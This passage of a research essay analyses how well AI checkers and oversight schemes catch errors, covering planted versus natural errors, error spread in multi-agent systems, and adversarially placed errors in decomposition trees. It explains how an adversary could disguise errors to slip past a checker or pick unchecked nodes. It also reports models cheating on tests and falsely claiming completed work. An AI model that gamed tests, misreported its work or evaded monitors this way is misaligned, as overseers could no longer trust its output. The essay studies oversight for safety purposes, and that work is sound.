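| McAleese and colleagues | Written by people and tried out on a critic | Already caught by a person | Planted |
| Mahmud | Made by automatically changing one operator | Found by simulating the hardware | Natural |

Mahmud's natural bugs are the better of the two samples because a simulator found them, regardless of whether a reviewer would have. But they came from small models of an earlier generation, and nobody had selected them for getting past a reviewer. The 5.6% miss rate on these bugs is therefore weak evidence of how often the reviewer would miss bugs that an adversary had tested against it.

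Labels can also be wrong. Six of the "buggy" designs in Mahmud's original set of 120 were equivalent to the correct version and had failed only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of the bugs that reviewers had apparently missed, and they made most models seem to share a blind spot for bugs from one source.

A high catch rate is also less impressive when a reviewer rejects almost everything. On the 114 designs that remained, GPT-4.1 missed 1.8% of the bugs but rejected 59% of the correct designs. Across all 12 models, reviewers rejected correct code 325 times and missed a bug 59 times. About half of the misses came from one weak model, Llama 3.3 70B, which flagged 74% of the buggy designs but identified the actual defect in only 41%.

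Asking the same reviewer again helped little. Mahmud sampled five answers per item from each of three models, and all five answers agreed on 93–94% of items. Taking the majority answer left accuracy the same or slightly lower, because the models repeated most of their errors in every attempt.

### Errors in research papers

Errors in research papers are closer to what worries people about AI-written safety research, and checkers do worse at finding them. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used two models to plant errors in papers that ICML accepted in 2025. Each change had to invalidate one of the paper's main claims, and the researchers filtered out trivial edits. Five models then listed the passages they considered most likely to contain an error, for 713 papers with planted errors.

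The best model, GPT 5, included the planted error among its first ten passages 39% of the time and among its first three 19% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 448 of the 713 errors but found only 20% of the full set in its first ten passages, so a model can evidently be much better at planting errors than at finding them. All five models date from 2025, and the best checkers can probably do better now.

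It is hard to say whether these models would find natural errors more easily. *FLAWS* contains only planted errors, while *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) collects natural ones from papers that their authors withdrew. That collection started with 6,018 withdrawn papers that might contain a critical error and ended with 1,225. Many authors had given only a vague reason for withdrawing. Like OpenAI's set of natural bugs, the collection leaves out errors that nobody noticed. Xi and colleagues add that a withdrawn paper may contain other errors besides the one reported, so a checker could find a real flaw and still be marked wrong.

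False alarms are a serious problem here too. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) tested three models on the full text of articles from eight journals, asking whether each article contained "clear errors". Gemma 3 27B said yes for almost every article, and GPT-OSS 120B did so for over 90% of the articles in six of the journals. On a yes-or-no test, either model would appear to catch nearly every planted error. Xi and colleagues avoid this by requiring the location of the error, but a person must then check up to ten passages per paper.

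### Searching a proof at several scales

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, first set a limit on false alarms. A checker may reject at most, say, 5% of valid solutions, and within that limit should reject as many invalid ones as possible. This suits research problems where valid solutions are rare and experts have time to read only a few candidates.

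Their method, OSVerify, separates the search for possible errors from the decision about whether each one matters:

1. A model splits a solution into two parts, and each part into two again, unless a part is too simple to split.
2. It looks for errors in the whole solution and in each part. It always sees the full solution, but concentrates on one part at a time.
3. A validator considers each suspected error 16 times. It decides whether the error is real and, if so, whether it is serious enough to invalidate the solution.
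4. The method rejects the solution if enough of the 16 verdicts on any one error call it serious.

Ought's judges had to assess a step without the rest of the review. OSVerify gives the model the whole solution even when it is examining one part, so the model can detect that the part conflicts with another or that a necessary case is missing.

Nie and colleagues compared this with having the same model judge the whole solution 16 times and count the votes. They deliberately used fairly weak models, to imitate problems that are too hard for the checker to solve. These are the shares of invalid solutions rejected by gpt-oss-120b when at most 5% of valid solutions could be rejected:

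| Problems | Invalid solutions | Votes on the whole solution | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 58 | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| Hard2Verify (competition problems) | 163 | 69% | 85% | 83% |
| First Proof (research problems) | 59 | 36% | 58% | 62% |

Even the trained validator accepted more than a third of the invalid solutions to research problems. When the limit was tightened so that OSVerify could reject no valid solutions, the untrained version caught no invalid solutions to the Putnam problems, while the trained version still caught 86%.

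The researchers also tried rejecting a solution if any one of the 16 whole-solution votes was negative. On the Putnam and First Proof problems, this rule rejected too many valid solutions to meet even a 10% limit with either model tested. It has the same weakness as Ought's strictest setting, where one bad judgement could cause a true claim to be rejected. OSVerify also rejects a solution for a single serious error, but only if many separate verdicts confirm that error.

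The search used about 187,000 tokens per solution on Hard2Verify, about half of them for the validator. But using the same number of tokens for more votes would have been less effective. With about 128,000 tokens per solution on the Putnam problems, voting caught 41% of invalid solutions, OSVerify 86% and the trained version 95%. Increasing the number of votes from 16 to 64 made no improvement.

These figures are somewhat inflated because Nie and colleagues set the rejection thresholds on the same solutions they used for the test. When they instead set the threshold on 100 other valid Putnam solutions, OSVerify caught 45 of the 58 invalid solutions and wrongly rejected 2 of the 50 valid ones. Voting caught none of the invalid solutions under the same 5% target.

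With stronger models, the method also found errors that earlier reviewers had missed. It found mathematical mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints that the team examined, and experts confirmed them. Correcting the mistakes did not change the main conclusions, so they were inconsequential to the root answer. In another mathematics paper, the method found a mistake that people and 12 rounds of AI review had missed. These cases show that errors can remain after extensive checking, but they don't provide a detection rate because nobody knows how many errors are left.

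All the errors in these tests came from models that were trying to solve the problem, not to deceive OSVerify. An adversary who knew the method would study its instructions, which tell the model to ignore omitted routine algebra but to flag an important step that is merely called obvious. The adversary would then probably make a false step look like routine algebra, and it might pass as too minor to mention, like the date discrepancy in the bus-lane example.

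### Errors that survive training

Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval leaves behind the errors reviewers miss. To illustrate, suppose a model makes 100 mistakes, 90 obvious and 10 subtle. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, and each round of training removes exactly the mistakes they caught.

| | Obvious mistakes | Subtle mistakes | Share that reviewers catch |
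|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90 | 10 | 82% |
| After one round | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| After two rounds | 0.9 | 8.1 | 18% |

The reviewers have not become worse, but the remaining mistakes are the ones they are bad at finding. After two rounds, the number of mistakes has fallen by a factor of 11, while the number that reviewers report has fallen by a factor of 50. A detection rate measured before training therefore greatly overestimates the share of mistakes that reviewers find afterwards. Real training does not remove mistakes this cleanly, and it may make the subtle ones more common if they win approval.

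Some experimental evidence supports the first half of this argument, that reviewers approve many faulty answers. McAleese and colleagues ran a version of CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that one person had rated "flawless". Most of these answers were not code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again using the critique. In 24% of these cases, that person agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% were rated similarly poorly. These percentages are not directly comparable, because the first covers only answers that the critic flagged. Still, training on the original ratings would have rewarded the faults in all of these answers.

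Expert reviewers miss errors too. Nie and colleagues re-examined the 42 Hard2Verify solutions that PhD-level mathematicians had labelled valid and found that five were invalid, which another expert confirmed. One of the five, a proof about an ant walking over a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles, relied on a false claim about how the pieces must fit together. A division into three rectangles disproves the claim. A developer who trained a model on the original labels would have counted all five proofs as correct.

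The argument also claims that training on such approval makes the remaining errors harder to catch. A direct test would compare a model's errors before and after training, using the same reviewers and an independent way to tell which answers are wrong. None of the experiments described here does this. In the closest case, OpenAI's contractors kept bugs that a critic had missed. McAleese and colleagues say this made the bugs noticeably more subtle, both for the research team and for model critics. Selecting errors that one checker misses can thus make them harder for other checkers to catch, but here people selected the errors deliberately.

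Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons for concern. Models make mistakes that people would not think to look for, such as naming a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the tested model what the test is about. Models also produce research quickly, which leaves reviewers less time for each paper. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely says it has finished in 29% of samples. They concede that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, but they worry about later models doing work that is harder to verify.

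Better checkers do not automatically solve this. If a developer trains a model on a critic's verdicts, the errors that survive will be the ones the critic misses. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics can introduce consistent biases of their own into the ratings, even while they help to correct human biases.

### Writing errors for a test

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) describe in detail how they produced a plausible wrong answer to each of 100 school mathematics problems. They needed these so that models could argue for the right and wrong answers in front of a weaker judge. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet think of possible mistakes, draft at least three wrong solutions to each problem, assess how plausible each was, and polish the best one.

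Their instructions asked for misunderstandings rather than slips in arithmetic, because the models arguing for the answers could have calculators. One suggestion was to misread "4 more than last time" as "last time was 4 more". They also warned against answers that a judge could rule out without doing the mathematics, such as a negative height, and against stylistic differences that would give the wrong solution away.

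Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues then measured how much better a model scored when it argued for the right answer than when it argued for the wrong one. On a scale with a maximum of 2, debate scored about 1.4, a judge who heard no arguments scored about 1.2, and a judge who questioned a single adviser scored about 0.3. These are averages over questions, and they point out that the worst case matters more for a powerful system, because one piece of vulnerable code may be enough to cause harm. They also note that their models argued for wrong answers because they were told to. A model with its own reasons to deceive might argue differently.

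Errors written for a test can be convincing but cover too few kinds of error. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators judged 164 of 196 faulty model-written programs to be students' work, and rated the models' errors as more plausible than real students' errors. But about two thirds of the models' errors involved a wrong condition or boundary. The students' errors were more varied, and 28% of their programs fell into a category for errors that fitted nowhere else. Testing a checker only on the models' programs would rarely expose it to errors of that kind.

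*Tricky²* (2026), a collection of programs with both human and model-made bugs, has a similar limitation. It had models insert exactly one bug of a listed type into each program. The paper acknowledges that natural model bugs would be more realistic, but says collecting enough of them is not feasible.

Limited variety in the planted errors matters much more if an adversary chooses the error. Suppose a checker always catches 90 of 100 kinds of planted error and never catches the other 10, so its measured detection rate is 90%. An adversary who knows which 10 it misses succeeds every time, and one who can test errors on a copy of the checker needs about ten attempts to find one that works. If the test included none of those 10 kinds, the measured rate would be 100%, but the adversary would still succeed.

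Planted errors can also be harder to detect than a real adversary's. The contractors at OpenAI had time to edit an answer and could test it on a critic. A compromised worker in a tree may see only one question, have no access to the checker and know little about the rest of the tree. Xi and colleagues removed easy errors from their set, so the detection rate of 39% may understate how often a checker would catch a clumsy saboteur. Unless testers know how their skill and access compare with a real adversary's, a detection rate on planted errors is neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often a checker would catch that adversary.

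Bowkis and colleagues propose a more demanding test. An attacking team would prompt a model to hide errors in a body of research, and a second team would try to find them with the help of models. The teams would record which kinds of error got through and which review methods caught them. This would test the combination of many results as well as single papers, and the attacking team could learn from each failure. An error that got through would be solid evidence of a weakness, but if the attacking team failed, a more capable model might still succeed.

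## Observed and injected errors in systems of language-model agents

A checker in a test reads one finished answer and reports what is wrong with it, but in a working system other workers receive the answer before anyone has judged it, and they may correct it, ignore it or build on it. Researchers have studied this in systems of language-model agents, which work through a task over many steps, using tools and sending each other messages. These systems split a task among workers and combine the results, so they show what happens to a wrong answer once other workers receive it. They are not deep decomposition trees, though, since most have only a few agents and in some the messages go back and forth rather than only upwards.

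### Where agents' own mistakes begin

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced the errors in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Most of the runs came from Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code, and CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a group of experts for each question. For each run, the researchers looked for the earliest error whose consequences reached the final failure.

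They introduce the problem with a run from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, which let it rename its account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and waited for Alex to reply until the run ended 81 turns later.

Errors in the failed runs also tended to start early and persist. The median error began 18% of the way through a run, and the visible failure came a median of 67% of the run later. In 42% of the runs, the first error was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as a fact it had never looked up or a check it had never carried out.

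If each failed run contained one error at a uniformly random point, the median position would be 50%. Recording only the earliest error would lower the median to 29% if every run contained two independent errors, and to 21% if every run contained three. Since Wang and colleagues found a second independent error in only about a third of the runs, the errors seem to cluster near the start. This may be partly because an early error has more time to ruin a run, so it is more likely to appear in a sample of failures.

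How failures start also varies between systems. In CaptainAgent, 20% of failures began when the manager gave its experts a garbled or substituted task, so they answered the wrong question. No Magentic-One failures began this way. Fabrications started 39% of failures in CaptainAgent and 7% in Magentic-One. An estimate that assumes the same error rate at every node would be wrong for both systems, and for CaptainAgent it would underestimate errors at the manager, where a mistake does the most damage.

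In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only 7 runs. In 41 they had the evidence but never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it but continued anyway. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response removed the error completely. Typically, the agents changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, and the problem then returned in another form.

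The sample excludes runs in which the agents corrected every mistake, so it does not show that agents rarely correct their mistakes. Even the failed runs include some successful repairs. In 11 of them, Wang and colleagues placed the start of the failure later than a human annotator had. In most of these, the annotator had marked a real mistake that the agents later fixed, and a different mistake caused the failure.

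Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026) are far more optimistic in *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, reporting that internal critics in their company's system of more than 50 agents intercept over 90% of errors before a user sees them. But the company's own count leaves out any errors that neither the critics nor the users noticed. The earlier sample contains only failures, so neither sample gives an overall repair rate.

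Wang and colleagues used a language model, Claude, to annotate the runs, and have not yet measured how well it agrees with people using the same protocol. The model's starting points were within one step of existing human labels in 59% of the runs where they could compare the two. The human labels also have problems. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in one public collection, the model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator. In 25 of these, the program that ran the agents then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The collection attributes 21 of those 25 failures to an agent other than the orchestrator. Counting only the agents as nodes would leave out the program that connects them, which wrote the root answer in these 25 runs.

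The errors in these runs cluster in particular places, and many look plausible because a model wrote them to fit the task. So they are not random in the sense of the table in the first section, even though nobody chose them. They also survived without anyone hiding the evidence against them. An adversary may therefore need less disguise than the tests on checkers suggest, at least in systems like these.

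### Errors that several workers share

Correlated errors lie between independent errors and placed ones. Chance decides which question causes trouble, but several workers then fail on it together. Suppose that two workers each answer 10% of questions wrongly. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, both are wrong with probability

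p² + ρp(1 − p)

which is 3.7% for a correlation of 0.3 and 10% for a correlation of 1.

Errors with a correlation of 1 coincide as often as an adversary with the same error rates could make them. But an adversary can also choose which questions the workers get wrong. If the root answer depends on one particular question, perfectly correlated workers both get it wrong 10% of the time, while an adversary who may corrupt 10% of the questions will always corrupt that one.

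Such errors can come from a shared model, from similar training data or from a faulty text that every worker reads. Using models from several providers, as Vijayaraghavan and colleagues recommend, mainly helps with the first two.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tested what happens when agents share a faulty text. They built six kinds of agent system, including a chain, a debate and a parallel vote, from each of three Qwen models. The systems answered questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. For the main comparison, a program changed one concrete detail, such as a name, date or quantity, in either the agents' shared input or a single agent's input.

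An error in the shared input lowered accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while an error in one agent's input lowered it by only about 2 to 4 points. The largest model was the most accurate without errors, but a shared error still lowered its accuracy by between 21 and 33 points. The drop also depended on how the agents were arranged. With one of the smaller models, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a mesh in which agents exchange messages widely, but only from 34% to 28% in a system with a feedback loop.

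This comparison does not isolate the effect of correlation, because a shared error also reaches more agents. The agents in the study play six roles. If six separate errors each lowered performance by 2 to 4 points and their effects added up, the total loss would be 12 to 24 points, close to the loss from a shared error. The number of affected agents could therefore explain most of the gap. A better test would give every agent a false detail in both conditions, with the same detail for all agents in one condition and a different detail for each agent in the other.

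Yu and colleagues also tried to predict how far an error would spread. They measured how much each agent's output changed when its input changed, then combined these measurements along the routes that messages take. The predicted ranking of the test conditions roughly matched the observed one, with a rank correlation of about 0.84. A simpler method that ignored the routes reached 0.36 to 0.58, depending on the model. Both figures are for predicting changes in the text of the final output, not the chance that the answer is wrong. Still, the results suggest that testing each agent separately can reveal a good deal about where an error would do damage, which could help a designer choose which node to protect or an adversary choose which to corrupt.

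### One faulty worker in six systems

The best-known comparison of structures is *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). It covers six systems built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, two for each of three structures. In linear systems, agents pass work along a chain. In flat systems, they talk as equals. In hierarchical systems, one agent directs others, which may also talk to each other.

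The researchers made one agent in each system faulty. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it would do its job while slipping in errors that are hard to notice, or left the agent unchanged and had a program alter a fifth of the lines or sentences in each of its messages. They then measured performance, out of 100, on writing code, solving mathematical puzzles, translating and judging texts.

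The average score fell by 5.5 points in hierarchical systems, 10.5 in flat ones and 23.7 in linear ones. The paper's conclusion gives larger drops for hierarchical systems, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two kinds of fault, without explaining the discrepancy. The averages also come from few systems, since only one of the two linear systems and one of the two flat ones handled all four tasks.

Huang and colleagues did not put a faulty agent in the final position of any system, so in decomposition-tree terms they corrupted a lower node and left the root intact. In one hierarchical system, the faulty agent was a debater and a sound judge gave the final answer. In the other, it was a solver whose work a sound critic reviewed. The ranking therefore suggests that a hierarchy protects against faulty lower nodes, but it gives little evidence about an adversary who can choose the judge.

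Huang and colleagues made higher-level agents faulty in two systems, neither of which was hierarchical. In Camel, where one agent gives instructions and another carries them out, the score for writing code was 25.3 when the instructing agent was faulty and 29.3 when the agent following instructions was. In MetaGPT, it was 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty engineer. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that agents that give instructions matter more. That is plausible, but the differences amount to only seven or eight of the 164 programming problems and could easily be chance.

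The content of the errors made a clearer difference. On GPT-3.5, the two kinds of fault did about the same damage, with the rewritten instructions lowering scores by 11.4 points and the altered lines by 12.1. On GPT-4o, the rewritten instructions lowered scores by 18.2 points and the altered lines by 11.3. GPT-4o was better at causing errors when instructed to, whereas GPT-3.5 agents often lost track of those instructions or failed to produce an error that was subtle enough.

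Adding more errors sometimes improved performance. Three systems did better when the program altered 60% of the lines in a message instead of 40%, because the mistakes became so obvious that other agents asked for corrections. Agents sometimes also fixed an older error while correcting an injected one. But a comment saying that a bug had been corrected could lead all six systems to accept faulty code. Because one well-disguised error can do more harm than many obvious ones, the number of errors is a poor measure of how much harm they will do.

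### The same message lost at three points

*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied the location of a fault more directly. Its systems worked on 100 tasks involving websites, software and a simulated company. In the sequential arrangement, a planner sends a request to a worker, which uses tools and passes evidence to a verifier, which reports to a decision agent. In the hierarchical arrangement, a supervisor replaces every agent except the worker. The flat arrangement is the same as the sequential one, except that the worker's evidence also goes directly to the decision agent.

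The researchers removed a message at one of three points: the request, the result a tool returns, or the evidence the worker hands over. The table gives the failure rates for one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, on website-administration tasks that the system completed when no message was lost. The last column is the plain average of the other three.

| Arrangement | Request lost | Tool result lost | Evidence lost | Average |
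|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 9% | 28% | 100% | 46% |
| Hierarchical | 5% | 38% | 100% | 48% |
| Flat | 13% | 24% | 6% | 14% |

The average failure rate across the three points is the rate expected if each fault were placed at one of them at random with equal probability, although Zhou and colleagues did not place faults this way. In the sequential arrangement, random placement would cause failure 46% of the time, while an adversary who chose the evidence would always cause it. In the flat arrangement, random placement would cause failure 14% of the time, and an adversary could raise this to 24% by choosing the tool result. Choosing the location therefore roughly doubles the failure rate.

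That is far less than the factor of 50 in the tree of 1,000 nodes. We would expect this from the earlier calculation, because these systems have only three places to attack and at least one of them is usually dangerous.

The runs also show why the location of an error matters. A worker that loses a tool result can sometimes request it again. Of 110 DeepSeek runs in the sequential and hierarchical arrangements, 82 received another table of data after losing the first, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 received no further table, and all of them failed. If evidence is lost when the worker hands it over, no agent fetches it again, because the worker has already stopped using tools.

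On the Reddit, software and company tasks, by contrast, losing the request or the tool result always caused failure, whatever the arrangement, because no later step recovered the information. Losing the evidence was much less harmful in the flat arrangement, which still succeeded 43% to 100% of the time, depending on the task and model. An error at the same node can therefore be harmless in one task and cause failure in another, as in the bus-lane tree.

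Across all the faults in the main experiment, the flat arrangement succeeded in 53.0% of runs, the sequential one in 3.3% and the hierarchical one in 3.2%. Huang and colleagues found hierarchical systems the most resilient, but the two studies use "hierarchical" to mean different things. Huang and colleagues attribute the resilience of their hierarchical systems to a higher-level agent that sees several attempts at the same sub-task, while the supervisor in the later study sees one worker's evidence, which arrives by one route. Both results fit the view that redundancy protects a system, whether or not it has a supervisor.

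The extra route helps only if the fault occurs after the two routes have separated, a limit that an adversary could exploit. For faults at the request or the tool result, the flat arrangement was less than one percentage point better than the others. In a smaller test, it succeeded in all 18 runs when the evidence on one route was corrupted, and in none of 18 when the corruption reached every route.

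Zhou and colleagues also tested different errors at one fixed location, the point where the worker hands over its evidence. They deleted the whole message, removed part of it or altered its content. When the whole message was missing, every failure came with an immediate warning sign. But 76% of the failures from partial messages and 26% of those from altered messages came without one. The extra route in the flat arrangement only reduced these silent failures from 17.6% of runs to 16.6%. Since it prevented most of the visible failures, the silent failures' share of the total rose from about a fifth to about half.

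A run can count as a failure even when its root answer is correct, because some tasks also require that the right evidence reaches the decision agent. One of the Reddit runs failed this way. The failure rates for partial messages therefore probably overstate the number of wrong answers. Even so, the type of content that caused the most failures clearly depended on the task. In the flat arrangement, altered evidence caused 99.6% of shopping runs to fail but only 3.1% of software runs. Partial evidence caused 53% of shopping runs and all software runs to fail.

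### Malicious nodes that often answer correctly

In distributed computing, a Byzantine fault is one where a node may do anything, including sending false messages. A classical result is that a network can generally reach agreement only if fewer than a third of its nodes are faulty in this way. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, say that networks of language-model agents often tolerate more faulty nodes than this. In their tests, networks of seven agents often gave the right answer when six were malicious.

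The six "malicious" agents ran GPT-3.5-turbo, and the seventh agent ran the stronger GPT-4o-mini. All seven received the same ordinary instructions to be helpful, and none was told to deceive. For each task, the researchers selected ten questions on which they expected the stronger model to do better.

On school mathematics problems, the networks reached the right answer 70% to 90% of the time. But before the agents exchanged any messages, 63% to 71% of their individual answers were correct. Even if the stronger model was always right, the "malicious" agents must have answered correctly at least 57% of the time. A network needs little fault tolerance when most of its members usually answer correctly. An adversary controlling six agents would make all six give the same wrong answer.

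The other task was a better test because the weaker agents usually failed it. It consisted of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty. Only about 23% to 34% of the initial answers were acceptable, and the result depended heavily on the stronger model's position. A star-shaped network, where every agent communicates through the centre, got nine of ten questions right with the stronger model at the centre and one right with it at the edge.

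Both cases used six weaker agents, so this comparison varies only their location. On the mathematics problems, the same move reduced the number of correct answers only from nine to eight. Position seems to matter much more when faulty nodes are usually wrong, as an adversary would make them.

Zheng and colleagues say that the networks remain robust even when malicious agents occupy critical positions. Their results for the star network on the second task contradict this. They also describe other placements, such as the root or the leaves of a tree, and a baseline with random placement, but report results by position only for the star.

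They then added a defence that gives more weight to confident agents. In one version, a small program reads each model's internal activations and estimates whether its answer is correct. With this version, the network chose the right answer to all ten questions in every arrangement, including the star with a weaker model at the centre. In that star, only two of the seven agents had the right answer after exchanging messages. The network still succeeded because the last step collects every agent's answer and picks the one with the highest average confidence. This step acts as the root, and they did not corrupt it in any of their tests.

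Another version asks each agent to state its own confidence. This version got only 20% to 40% of the dangerous-sounding questions right, even though no agent lied about its confidence the way an adversary would, by claiming to be certain.

### Separating location from content

Measuring the effect of placement requires comparing faults at chosen nodes with the same number of faults at random nodes. The four injection studies differ in how closely they follow this design.

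| Study | Where the faults were | What varied besides location | Results for random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Shared input or one agent's input | Number of agents affected; type of error | None |
| Huang and colleagues | One worker, plus two tests of higher-level agents | Type, number and subtlety of errors | None |
| Zhou and colleagues | Three fixed points | Type of fault, mainly at the last point | None, but one can average the three points |
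| Zheng and colleagues | Centre or edge of a star | Nothing, within the star | None reported separately |

Most of the evidence from Huang and colleagues concerns the content of errors, because their main experiment keeps the faulty agent in one position in each system. Zhou and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues keep the fault the same and change its position. But the faults they use, a lost message and a weaker model, are milder than an adversary, who would write a different wrong answer for each node.

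This makes the missing experiment harder to design, because nodes in a decomposition tree answer different questions and a researcher can't simply move one wrong answer from node to node. A fair comparison would let the same adversary write the most harmful answer it can, at a randomly assigned node in one condition and at a node of its choice in the other. The gap between semi-random and placed errors would then be the difference in how often the root answer is wrong. The tree would also need to be much larger than these systems, with many nodes that are harmless for the task, because the calculation predicts the largest gap for such trees.

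## What placed errors require of node reliability and checking

Whoever runs a decomposition tree usually has fewer checks than nodes and must decide where to use them. The best allocation depends on whether the errors are random or placed by an adversary.

### From an average to a maximum

Let w_i be the harm that an error at node i does if it survives, c_i the probability that a checker inspects the node, and d_i the probability that an inspection reveals the error. The expected harm from an error at node i is w_i(1 − c_i d_i). If errors fall at random, the overseer should make the average expected harm small. An adversary who knows these values will pick the node where the expected harm is largest, so against an adversary the overseer should make the maximum small.

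Suppose that errors at three nodes do 10, 5 and 1 points of harm, that a check catches 80% of errors, and that the overseer can make only one check. If errors are random, the overseer should always check the first node, which leaves expected harms of 2, 5 and 1. An adversary would then attack the second node and do 5 points of harm. The overseer can do better against an adversary by checking the first node 75% of the time and the second 25% of the time, which leaves expected harms of 4, 4 and 1. This raises the average from 2.7 to 3 but lowers the maximum from 5 to 4.

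In general, the overseer picks a ceiling v and checks each node whose harm exceeds v just often enough to bring it down to v:

c_i = (1 − v/w_i) / d_i

The overseer then lowers v until all the available checks are used. Sometimes the formula gives a c_i above 1, which a single check can't provide. If disguise cut the detection rate at the first node to 30%, an error there would still do 7 points of expected harm even if someone inspected the node every time.

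Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study a similar problem for fraud in applications for welfare and credit. An authority commits to an audit policy, and the applicants then settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the authority. The paper gives efficient algorithms for finding the best policy, including when the audit budget is limited.

### When checks deter a worker

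Checks can also discourage a worker from planting an error in the first place. Suppose the worker gains w if the error survives and loses L if a checker catches it. (Using w for both the worker's gain and the harm assumes that the two are equal, which they need not be.) The worker expects to gain w(1 − cd) − Lcd, and this is zero or less when

c·d ≥ w / (w + L)

If the worker stands to lose four times what it could gain, a 20% chance of being caught is enough to deter it. The overseer then has to check a quarter of the answers if its checks catch 80% of errors, or two thirds if they catch 30%. If the loss only equals the gain, the chance of being caught has to be 50%, which the overseer can't reach with checks that catch 30% of errors, even if it checks every answer.

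Belenkiy, Chase and colleagues (2008), in *Incentivizing Outsourced Computation*, derived an equivalent condition for a "boss" who pays contractors to run computations. If a cheat is caught with probability p, the fine must be at least (1 − p)/p times the reward, so a 10% chance of being caught requires a fine of at least nine times the reward. The boss gives jobs only to contractors with enough credit to pay the fine.

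The condition assumes that the overseer keeps checking. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys work that treats the inspector as a player too. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a model that solves problems and a second model that audits it. Suppose the auditor earns 10 points for catching a wrong answer, loses 2 for a false alarm and loses 1 for each audit. In equilibrium, the solver behaves well 75% of the time, because at that rate the auditor breaks even on average when it audits. If the solver gains 1 point by misbehaving and loses 4 when it fails an audit, the auditor checks 25% of answers. Doubling the solver's penalty halves the audit rate to 12.5% and leaves the solver's behaviour unchanged.

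This equilibrium isn't generally stable, so Agarwal, Lin and colleagues adjust both models' rewards during training. They report up to 52% fewer hallucinations on programming benchmarks with a small model. They use "incentive" to mean only that training makes a behaviour more likely, and don't claim that the model reasons about rewards.

An overseer can avoid the problem by committing in advance to a random schedule of checks. In the model in *Recursive inspection games* (Von Stengel, 2016), an inspectee who faces such a commitment acts legally as long as inspections remain. But in a decomposition tree, the combining steps near the root come last, and a single error is most likely to be fatal there. If the workers can see that the overseer has no checks left by then, nothing deters them from making an error.

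Delay also weakens deterrence. *Blackwell Boundaries* (2026) considers an overseer who collects n signals about an AI agent, one per period, and restricts the agent if any of them is a warning. In one case, each signal reveals a deviation 40% of the time, and the overseer can deter gains of up to δⁿ(1 − 0.6ⁿ)L, where δ is how much the agent values the next period relative to this one. If δ is 0.9, three signals deter gains of up to 57% of L. Ten signals are almost certain to include a warning after a deviation, but they deter gains of only up to 35% of L, slightly less than one signal does.

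Some adversaries have little or nothing to lose. Someone who poisons a document loses nothing when a checker catches the worker who read it. A worker who is about to quit doesn't mind dismissal. Errors that training has fitted to the reviewers involve no decision that a penalty could change. A model with aims of its own might lose its deployment or be retrained, but nobody knows how to quantify that loss. The condition suits schemes like Golle and Stubblebine's in *Distributed Computing with Payout*, which assumes that participants want money.

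Fines can still limit a malicious contractor that isn't deterred, because it has to earn enough to stay in business. If the chance of being caught is 20% and the fine is 25 times the reward, Belenkiy and colleagues' formula lets such a contractor corrupt at most 19% of its jobs. But this limits only the rate of corruption, so a contractor can do four or five routine jobs honestly and use the earnings to cover the expected loss from one wrong answer at a fatal node.

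### A hundred checks for a thousand nodes

The earlier tree had 1,000 nodes, 20 of them fatal. Suppose its overseer has 100 checks, each of which catches 80% of errors. The table shows the probability that an error at a fatal node survives, both at this detection rate and when disguising the error lowers the rate to 30%.

| Use of the 100 checks | Checks catch 80% | Checks catch 30% |
|---|---|---|
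| One check on each of 100 random nodes | 92% | 97% |
| Five independent checks on each fatal node | 0.03% | 17% |
| Five checks on each fatal node, all with the same blind spot | 20% | 70% |
| Fatal node missing from the overseer's map | 100% | 100% |

Uniform checking does badly because it leaves nine out of ten fatal nodes unchecked. If five independent checks each miss an error with probability 0.2, all five miss it with probability 0.2⁵, or about 0.0003. If the checkers all miss the same errors, five checks are no better than one.

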